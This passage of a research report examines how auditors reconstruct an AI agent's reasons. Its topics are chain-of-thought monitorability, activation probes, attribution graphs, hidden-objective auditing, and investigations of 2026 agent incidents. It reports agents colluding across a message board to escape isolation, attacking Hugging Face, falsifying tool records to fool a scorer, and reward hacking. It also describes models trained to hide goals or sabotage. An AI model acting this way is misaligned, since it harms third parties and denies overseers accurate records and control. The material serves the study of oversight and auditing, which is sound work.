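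The review also warns against blaming direct grading alone. Training on replies creates pressure too, and a model trained on text from an earlier model may inherit that model's habits. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that training on a harmless-looking change of writing style could make reasoning less revealing, even though none of the training examples involved hiding anything. In several tests, asking those models to be open about what influenced them recovered much of the loss. A lender could try the same with its agent, provided it checked the result with counterfactual reruns.

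The same paper describes an OpenAI study from November 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* It found that Astra-class models gained more control over their chains of thought during reinforcement learning. Other models also gained control when OpenAI trained them on reasoning from a model that had more of it, so a developer could pass this control on to a new model without noticing. OpenAI had earlier treated weak control as good news, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. OpenAI is still investigating why Astra differs, and is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the reasoning was not the cause.

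Models with more control over their written reasoning are sometimes easier to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared twelve models and found that the ability to leave things out sometimes went with lower monitorability, while the ability to add text or change its style mostly went with higher monitorability. The paper recommends reporting these abilities separately because one combined score can hide the difference.

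### Training a model to write more useful reasoning

Developers also have a financial reason to shorten reasoning, since every token takes computing power. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how much this hinders a monitor and tried to reverse the effect. They first trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to answer science questions with less reasoning. Another model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was, and the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a related set of questions.

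They then trained the model to write reasoning that carries more information about its output. For each prompt, the model produces several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for one of these pairs is:

reward = [log P(output | prompt, its own reasoning) − log average P(output | prompt, each chain of thought)] / output length

Suppose the loan agent writes four chains of thought about the same application, and the first ends in a refusal. The probability of that refusal is 0.9 after the first chain, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 after the other three. The average is 0.5, so the reward before dividing by length is log(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.59. If the refusal were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because a reader would learn nothing about the decision from the reasoning.

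The method concentrates on the less informative chains of thought. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow from given reasoning, which discourages the model from inventing a private code. It does not use a monitor's verdicts, so it does not reward the model for evading a particular monitor.

The training recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On two other sets of questions, it recovered 42% and 24%. A separate experiment started with a programming model that had learned to cheat without revealing it to a monitor. The share of cheats the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The model's rate of cheating also fell from 86% to 27%.

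These gains are useful, but the method rewards reasoning that predicts the output, and such reasoning can leave out some of what caused it. If the employer's address led the loan agent to write "this debt is too high to accept", that sentence could predict the refusal almost perfectly. The agent would earn a high reward without mentioning the address.

### What customers can read

A model may write detailed reasoning that its user never sees. Davies and Bearman argue that developers have reason to withhold this text because competitors could use it to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

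What outsiders receive ranges from the full text to nothing, with large differences in what they can keep as evidence:

| What the user receives | Example | What a lender could keep about the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Models with downloadable weights, run on the user's own computers | The whole chain of thought, which an auditor can cut, change and restart |
| Summary | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 in Duzan and Cooper Stickland's tests | A shorter account that may omit the sentence about the deadline |
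| Encrypted block | OpenAI's compaction service, which carries earlier reasoning forward | A file that the lender can store but not read |
| Nothing | GPT-5.6 Sol when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its comparison | Actions, tool results and the stated reason |

Access to reasoning can change from one model to the next, for researchers as well as paying customers. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing, and it had comparable results for GPT-5.5. It had no access to the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released between the two. A bank that moves its loan agent to a newer model could lose part of its record without changing anything in its own software. The bank should therefore check the terms for the exact model and service before each change.

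If the bank has access to the raw reasoning text, it mainly needs to save it when the agent runs, because a rerun would produce new reasoning. The saved text may include details of an applicant's finances or, in a hospital, a patient's history, so it needs the same access controls as the rest of the trace.

A summary of an agent's reasoning needs to be labeled as a summary. If it doesn't mention a deadline, for example, an auditor cannot tell whether the deadline was missing from the original reasoning or only from the summary. Restarting the agent from a summary is also a different experiment from restarting it at a point in the original text, because the model receives different words.

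An encrypted block may help the agent continue its work, but it helps an investigation only if somebody can later decrypt it. A bank or hospital could ask the provider to keep the ability to decrypt the block for as long as the records must last, and to open it for an auditor or regulator. If the provider will not agree, the organization can choose a model whose weights it can run itself, though it would have to maintain the model and perhaps accept weaker performance. It can also limit the agent to decisions that the organization can justify from inputs, rules and tests alone.

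Independent evaluators sometimes see more of a model's reasoning than customers do. Davies and Bearman report that the developers in a pilot assessment by METR shared raw chains of thought from internal models under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said that it may grant such access for a specific purpose. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that under the EU's code of practice, reporting on monitorability becomes a filing to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. A regulator could therefore know more about a model's reasoning than a bank that relies on the model.

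### Five things developers could disclose

Davies and Bearman argue that developers should regularly publish a small set of indicators, so that outsiders can see monitorability change before a serious failure. They started with 21 candidates and scored each one for how informative it would be and how practical it would be to measure, check and publish. They chose five, one for each condition that they think monitoring depends on, and compared them with the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind:

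| Indicator | What the developer would provide | Practice by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details for qualified outsiders | Limited sharing with evaluators |
| Naturalness | A readability score from 0 to 4 on several types of task | All three report evidence, and Google DeepMind uses a score like this one |
| Faithfulness | Results from tests for several kinds of unfaithful reasoning | OpenAI and Anthropic report some tests, but nobody reports a full set |
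| Detection | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitoring system | All three report results from different tests |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | All three report comparisons, with different tasks and measures |

No company reports every indicator, but each indicator has been reported by at least one company, which suggests that full disclosure is feasible. Comparing the companies is much harder because they mostly run private tests on their own models, which outsiders can't repeat without the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend another audit by evaluators who work inside the companies or by an independent verification body. Their selection also involves judgement, since one author assigned the original scores and another reviewed them, with advice from about ten researchers.

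A lender choosing a model would find the faithfulness and uplift results most useful. Davies and Bearman want the uplift tests to include a case of biased reasoning, which is closer to the disputed refusal than sabotage is.

Publishing monitorability results may not be enough to stop monitorability from declining. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, but a developer can still accept a decline that these evaluations reveal. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI disclosed Astra's weaker monitorability, drew heavy criticism for it and released the model anyway.

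## Can goals and plans be read from a model's activations?

Anyone who has a model's weights can recompute its activations from a complete trace, even if the model wrote no reasoning. Researchers have decoded parts of plans from activations, such as an agent's next few moves or the word that will end a line of verse. They have also uncovered goals that other researchers had trained models to hide, though automated auditors often miss them. Decoding information from activations doesn't show that the model used it. To show that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, and they have mostly done this on short tasks.

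### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small model that predicts some property from activations. To build one for the loan agent, an auditor could collect thousands of runs, label each by whether the deadline was near, and save the activations at the last token before each decision. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activations by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

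P(deadline near | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b so that the probabilities fit the labels. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. The auditor then tests the probe on runs it wasn't trained on.

A high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. For example, a large enough probe trained to predict whether an applicant's employer is stable could memorise the label for each employer. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. Here, the auditor would randomly give each employer one of two labels, train a second probe on them, and test both probes on new applications that mention the same employers. If the first probe scores 90% on the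 real labels and the second scores 88% on the random ones, the first score is weak evidence that the network represents stability.

A probe can also pass this check without revealing anything that isn't already in the trace. The deadline is in the prompt, so a probe that detects it shows only that the network has processed its input. Probes are more useful for things the text doesn't state, such as what the agent will do next or what it has inferred about an applicant.

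### A map and a plan in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. The agent saw a square grid with walls, drawn in text, and moved one cell at a time towards a goal cell. The researchers made 300 grids, ranging from 7×7 to 15×15 cells and from fully open to maze-like, and ran the agent ten times on each.

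They first tested the agent's behaviour. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Walls had a larger effect than grid size, as 100% of moves were optimal on open grids but only 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on quirks of particular layouts.

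The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the key opened nothing, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key, the agent collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that the agent had learned to associate keys with progress in games, though an observer might conclude that it wanted keys.

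Next, they trained probes to reconstruct the grid from activations. Each probe received the activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid. A small neural network classified up to 75.7% of cells correctly, on 11×11 grids, while a linear probe reached 39.1%. The model may store the map in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the neural network may have worked out part of the map itself rather than reading it from the activations. The decoded maps usually showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right places, within two steps on average even on the largest grids, but they were blurred, with several neighbouring cells marked as well, and they showed the walls poorly.

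A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves. It had to produce all ten at once, so that it couldn't build a sensible route by working out each move from the one before. The researchers compared activations from just before the model's written reasoning with activations from just after it:

| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of a cell | 75% | 60% |
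| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower |

After the model had reasoned, the probes recovered less of the map and the longer route but more of the next move. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the map towards the next move. An auditor looking for a plan should therefore also examine activations from before the reasoning, since the next move may be easy to read in the text by the time the reasoning ends.

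An accuracy of 7.3% on five moves is well above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but a probe that repeated one likely move would also beat random guessing, because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps. The largest probe didn't consistently do best, as it probably would have if the probes were solving the mazes themselves. This is better evidence that the probes were reading plans from the model's activations.

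The researchers also checked whether the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% were, as were 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. They argue that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but an inaccurate map will sometimes fit a wrong move by chance, because there are only four moves and often two of them are optimal. Comparing the 58% with the figure for scrambled maps would show how much of the match is due to chance.

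The agent could see the whole grid, had nothing to remember and pursued a goal stated in the prompt. The study therefore tested whether an agent represents a known task, not whether an auditor could discover an unknown goal. The loan agent, by contrast, has to fetch information, apply rules that conflict with the deadline and work through many cases. The researchers avoided partly hidden layouts even in grid worlds, because language-model agents, including leading ones, kept doubling back in them, which made it hard to tell confusion from a lack of direction.

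### Decoded information and used information

The grid-world study also shows why a successful probe doesn't prove that the model used what the probe decoded. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in the input, then used activation patching to swap activations between the original and changed versions. Patching changed the agent's choices only when it replaced the activations in every layer at once, at either the grid tokens or the token just before the move. Patching a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had read the map had no effect. The network may have held the same information elsewhere, or the decoded copy may have been a by-product that didn't influence the move.

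To test whether the loan agent used what the deadline probe found, the auditor could remove the part of the activations that the probe relies on:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) × w

After this change, w · h′ is zero, so the probe's output no longer depends on the case. The auditor lets the network continue from h′ and compares the probability of a refusal with and without the change. If it falls from 0.62 to 0.20, the removed part probably contributed to the decision. Damaging a network can change its output for reasons unrelated to the deadline, so the auditor should also remove a random part of the same size for comparison, and check that the agent can still calculate the ratio.

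A null result is harder to interpret. If the probability stays at 0.62, the deadline may still have influenced the refusal through other layers or positions, as the grid-world patching suggests. The network may also use the information in a form the probe's weights don't match.

### Attribution graphs

A probe looks for one property that the researcher has chosen. An attribution graph traces the steps between a prompt and an output without requiring a list of those steps in advance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It works as follows:

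1. Researchers train a replacement for part of the network. It is made of features, which are units that are each active on only a few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Their replacement had 30 million.
2. They run a prompt through the replacement and add correction terms wherever its activations differ from the original's. They copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
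3. They calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later features and the output, and delete the weak links.
4. They label the remaining features by looking at the texts that activate them, and group similar ones.
5. They suppress or swap those groups in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model.

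Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". The graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had used the intermediate step. The graph also had a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that the model used a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

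The clearest evidence of planning came from rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the second line's last word and some of the words before it. The researchers then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The model may not have planned the others, or the replacement model used to study it may have lacked the right features.

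When adding 36 and 59, the model used a different method from the one it described. It estimated the rough size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another, then combined them to get 95. Asked how it had done this, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do sums by a different process. The loan agent could similarly have learned to write "high debt and unstable employment" from refusal letters without learning to decide on those grounds.

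In another case, a user suggested an answer to a hard calculation. The graph showed the model working backwards from the suggestion to find an intermediate number that would produce it, although its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. But the graph couldn't show why the model attended to the suggestion, because the method takes attention patterns as given. Similarly, a graph of the loan decision might show that the deadline raised the probability of a refusal, but it wouldn't show why the model attended more to the deadline than to the referral rule.

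Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in their successful examples, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and they chose those examples because the method had worked. An auditor investigating a disputed refusal has to examine that refusal, even if the method works poorly on it.

### Describing activations in words

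Newer tools use language models to turn activations into text. An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations, such as "Does the model think it is being tested?" *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) found that oracles matched or beat earlier methods on several auditing tests. But a question can suggest its own answer, so an oracle asked whether a deadline mattered might produce a plausible story about deadlines without relying on the activations.

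A natural language autoencoder avoids the leading question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a short description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both learn to reduce the reconstruction error, which the researchers report as:

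fraction explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

Their tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. This score measures how well the text preserves the activation, and doesn't directly reward true statements.

The researchers repeated the couplet test on Claude Opus 4.6, and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to alter the model. The new rhyme appeared about half the time.

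They also examined a case closer to an agent's work, in which the user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. An action log would show that the agent had ignored the tool's result, but not that it already had an answer.

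These descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that aren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, because nobody knows what the model's actual thoughts are. They reported that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. However, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased under the standard training method, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour.

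Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help explain behaviour that nobody has planted in *Would this change your answer?*. In one example, a model misread a line of code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two variables. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts of many such cases, each with a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to estimate whether the change would alter the behaviour. In some trials it could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of features.

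None of the three tools improved on the transcript alone. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions identified the first as the cause of the second in only 0.6% of the cases where the change altered the behaviour. The study didn't allow interventions, and better tools might find causal links that these missed. But whether the agent would have refused without the deadline is also a question about cause, and the auditor can answer it more directly by rerunning the case without the deadline.

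### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test auditing methods by giving a model a hidden goal and asking others to find it. In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on made-up documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was exploiting them.

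Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Between them, the teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. A lender using a commercial model would normally lack those samples too.

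Lindsey and colleagues later traced how the objective worked. A feature for reward-model biases was active in all 100 of their short prompts when these were formatted as a chat, but in only one without that formatting. When the model wrote a poem, it often added an unrequested verse about the poem itself, in line with one of the supposed biases. In one example, suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of this verse from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence that the model both represented the objective and used it.

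The chocolate habit worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model said "Chocolate", mostly because training had linked chocolate directly to recipes. The bias features had a weaker effect, but suppressing them still changed the answer to "vegetables". One answer can therefore come partly from a goal and partly from habit. The loan agent might refuse a borderline applicant because it prioritizes closing cases, because it has learned to associate ratios above 40% with refusals, or for both reasons.

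Anthropic has since replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can repeat the exercise without remembering the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many parallel runs. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to its success. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools. The two projects used different auditing agents, so their success rates aren't directly comparable. The second result shows that auditors can sometimes find the objective without the training data, though most attempts failed.

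Planted goals may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after specialised training. Adding the difference in activations to a model made it write text much like the training material. Goals that develop during ordinary training may not leave such a concentrated trace.

*AuditBench* tested a wider range of targets, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one extra set of tools, then make ten guesses:

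| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only, all models | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best prompting tool, all models | 58.0% |
| Chat only, on the models that were easiest to audit | 40.2% |
| Chat and internal tools, on the same models (average) | 46.9% |

The best prompting tool had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Internal tools helped on the easiest targets, but on models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by about four percentage points on average. Steering models towards honesty was harmful overall, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to pursue false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes received the right clue but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

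Auditors do better when a model doesn't try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent to examine five models. Anthropic had trained three of them to sabotage the company, but had not trained them to conceal it. The person and the agent identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Five models are too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

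### Long runs and closed weights

An agent working through a loan queue might process 500,000 tokens over thousands of steps. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about each activation it reads. At 300 tokens per activation, describing one layer's activations over the whole run would take 150 million tokens. Anthropic considers it impractical to run the method on every token of a long transcript, so an auditor has to choose which activations to have described.

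Sampling tokens can miss signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in Opus 4.6 by applying their tool to 50 random tokens in each of many test runs. In several tests, the tool's descriptions contained signs of suspicion that the model had not mentioned in its text. But in a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's own text did. The responses were thousands of tokens long and mentioned the suspicion only briefly, and even descriptions of tokens near the mention left it out.

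*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) tests a way to cover long transcripts by averaging activations over up to 256 tokens, which would reduce the loan run to about 2,000 descriptions. In some test cases, the small model Qwen3-8B was given a clerical task with a broken tool and invented a record without disclosing it. Averaging made signs of the invention easier to detect until the window became longer than the invented passage. In another test, a secret word showed up mainly at one position, and averaging hid it. Averaging could also hide a brief moment in which the loan agent ranked the deadline above the referral rule.

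Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions could show that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither improving the tool nor training beyond an early stage raised its score, possibly because activations carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

Much of an agent's state is outside the network, in notes, databases, summaries and messages from other agents, and an auditor can't tell from the activations at the refusal how that material was produced. If a summary left out the referral rule, the auditor would have to examine the model while it was writing the summary. That requires keeping the original text and knowing which model summarized it.

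A lender that uses a model through a hosted service cannot access the model's activations. It could form hypotheses by studying a similar model with downloadable weights, but that model may reach the same decision in a different way. The provider could run interpretability tools itself, as Anthropic did before releasing Opus 4.6. It could examine an old loan refusal only if it had kept the original model, the inputs and any reasoning it withheld from the lender.

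### What activations could settle about the loan

If the provider agrees to help and has everything it needs, it can recompute the activations up to the point of decision and directly calculate the probability of a refusal there. The result then describes this applicant's case rather than an average over new runs. Any interventions start from the same point.

The most valuable test might concern the employer's address. If changing the address in the input lowers the probability of a refusal, the agent might have used it to judge the applicant's commute or to guess the applicant's ethnicity. Natural language autoencoders have revealed traits that models inferred from context, such as a user's gender or occupation, so the provider could use them to look for an inferred ethnicity. If it found one, and confirmed it with a probe that passed a control task, it could alter the part of the activations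 that represents ethnicity without changing the address. If the probability of a refusal then fell from 0.62 to 0.45, but changed little after random alterations of the same size, that would be strong evidence that the inferred ethnicity contributed to the refusal.

Activations might show whether the agent put closing cases first or took the deadline as permission to skip referrals, which masking the deadline can't show. If descriptions of the activations at several neighbouring tokens mentioned such permission, the provider could edit the descriptions, convert them back into activations and see whether the agent became more likely to make a referral. This test would be valid only if the edit changed the agent's belief that it had permission and little else, which is difficult to verify.

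Even a successful test would explain only part of one refusal. Showing that the agent has a lasting goal of clearing the queue would require evidence from other applicants and deadlines. If the tools found no sign of an inferred ethnicity, the lender still couldn't rule out discrimination, because the network might represent ethnicity in a form the tools can't read. The lender would still have to compare the agent's decisions on large numbers of matched applications.

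## What have investigators recovered after real incidents?

Two groups of investigators examined serious incidents involving AI agents in 2026, working mainly from text the agents had read or written. Staff from METR and Redwood Research reconstructed how OpenAI agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They traced many subgoals from one agent to another, but couldn't rerun the main model to test the reasons it gave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 after it had targeted a real software developer. Once the attack was under way, correcting the model's stated reason for it barely changed what the model did.

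### The evidence from OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, as summarised by Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, models in internal testing got around controls that should have blocked internet access.

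OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, relies on a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that include the raw chain of thought. Most of the transcripts are very long, and many run to millions of tokens.

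At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack. The team could learn little from these about agents that stayed out of it. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agent had used the message board. To check how complete this evidence was, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained slightly more than 90% of that activity.

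### Following a subgoal from agent to agent

The team matched each message with the agents that wrote and read it. When one agent assigned work to another, the team could read the recipient's transcript to see what it did with the assignment and whether it passed any of the work on.

One coordinating agent had the same task as the agent that founded the board but a much larger budget, so the founder handed over its notes. The coordinator then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the team sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

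For those nine agents, part of the goal decomposition had happened in another agent's run, but receiving an assignment doesn't prove that they acted because of it. An OpenAI researcher told the team that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. This might explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions, but the investigation didn't cover training.

The investigators guessed at some links in these chains. The agent that found working Hugging Face credentials was probably carrying out another agent's assignment. The investigators inferred who had sent it from a remark in its reasoning about whom it needed to report to. They wrote up this episode after they had left OpenAI's offices. They had also assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in a shared project, until they learned on their third visit that it was an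 agent's name.

### Why the agents attacked

METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to find out how the scoring system worked, rather than to steal answers. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, often correctly, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the required way. The agents had also worked out the flags, but they didn't submit them because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. Most of the board's activity in the day or so before the attack concerned ways around this check, and the attack grew out of that work.

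OpenAI hadn't implemented the check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they had. An auditor who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have thought the attack pointless. An agent's goals are hard to separate from its beliefs using behaviour alone, but here the agents' written reasoning showed what they believed about the scoring. Their conduct supports this too, since some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their task, which makes sense only if they thought seeing it would count against them.

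Some agents ran experiments to help the others even though this would probably ruin their own tasks, so a wish for a high score doesn't fully explain their behaviour. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment, but joined because they thought the shared research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part. The coordinator also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to exploit, but the investigators couldn't find out why it thought so.

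These findings come from reading what the agents wrote, and the team couldn't test them on the model responsible. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident, and the company said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Nobody could therefore remove the other agents' requests from the input, or correct the false belief about the scorer, and see whether an agent still joined. The conclusion about motive is well supported as an account of what the agents wrote, and it fits what they did, but how much each consideration contributed is unknown.

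### Gaps and falsified records

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, and some seemed to stop early. A large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators never learned why, and they couldn't say how those agents would have finished their tasks.

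Agents had also falsified some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool records that didn't match what had happened. Every case the team found was a small test and easy to recognise. However, the team's automated search missed some known cases, and a more ambitious falsification would be harder to detect. Agents that explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts wrote about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Agents showed little interest in altering their chain of thought, so the investigators had some reason to trust it more than the tool records.

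The message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages, but can't rule it out. A lender can avoid this doubt by storing traces where the agent can't access them.

### Who set the terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. These limits excluded similar behaviour during training, which went back to May, and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems. They also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The investigators could therefore describe the agents' goals during the attack but not where those goals came from.

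OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, and allowed only 30 of the private version's more than 100 verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The published report paraphrases many of the rest. METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its team knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. The team acknowledges that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but stands by its findings.

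OpenAI's separate report drew partly on the team's work, and the team didn't see it in advance or check its claims, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent investigations. Kumari describes an open letter from October in which about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for independent oversight and a registry of serious incidents, and argued that voluntary commitments by the industry may not be enough. The letter was about advanced AI as a whole, but the objection applies here because METR's access depended on an invitation from the company it was investigating.

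### Using AI to read the transcripts

Nobody could have read all this material in six days. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had 2 million tokens, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents split the work among other agents and picked out passages for people to inspect.

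These analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators often had to rely on this work without checking the underlying transcript. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators caught both errors only after some time and expect that others remain.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one episode, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project and gave it an innocent description. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second review by the same model can repeat this bias. When the team asked another analyst to review the episode, it replied that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, since other agents had approved the change.

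GPT-5.6 Sol had a further conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on it. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught them. They still think the work would have been impossible in the time available without AI, but they are less sure of their conclusions than they would be for an incident small enough to review by hand.

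Anthropic faced a different problem in finding the relevant transcripts. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. While gathering material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. This set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

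A lender that uses AI to review its loan agent's files could measure such errors in advance. It could add some refusals with known causes to the files, count how many the AI reviewer explains correctly, and have another developer's model repeat the review.

### Testing Mythos 5's stated reason

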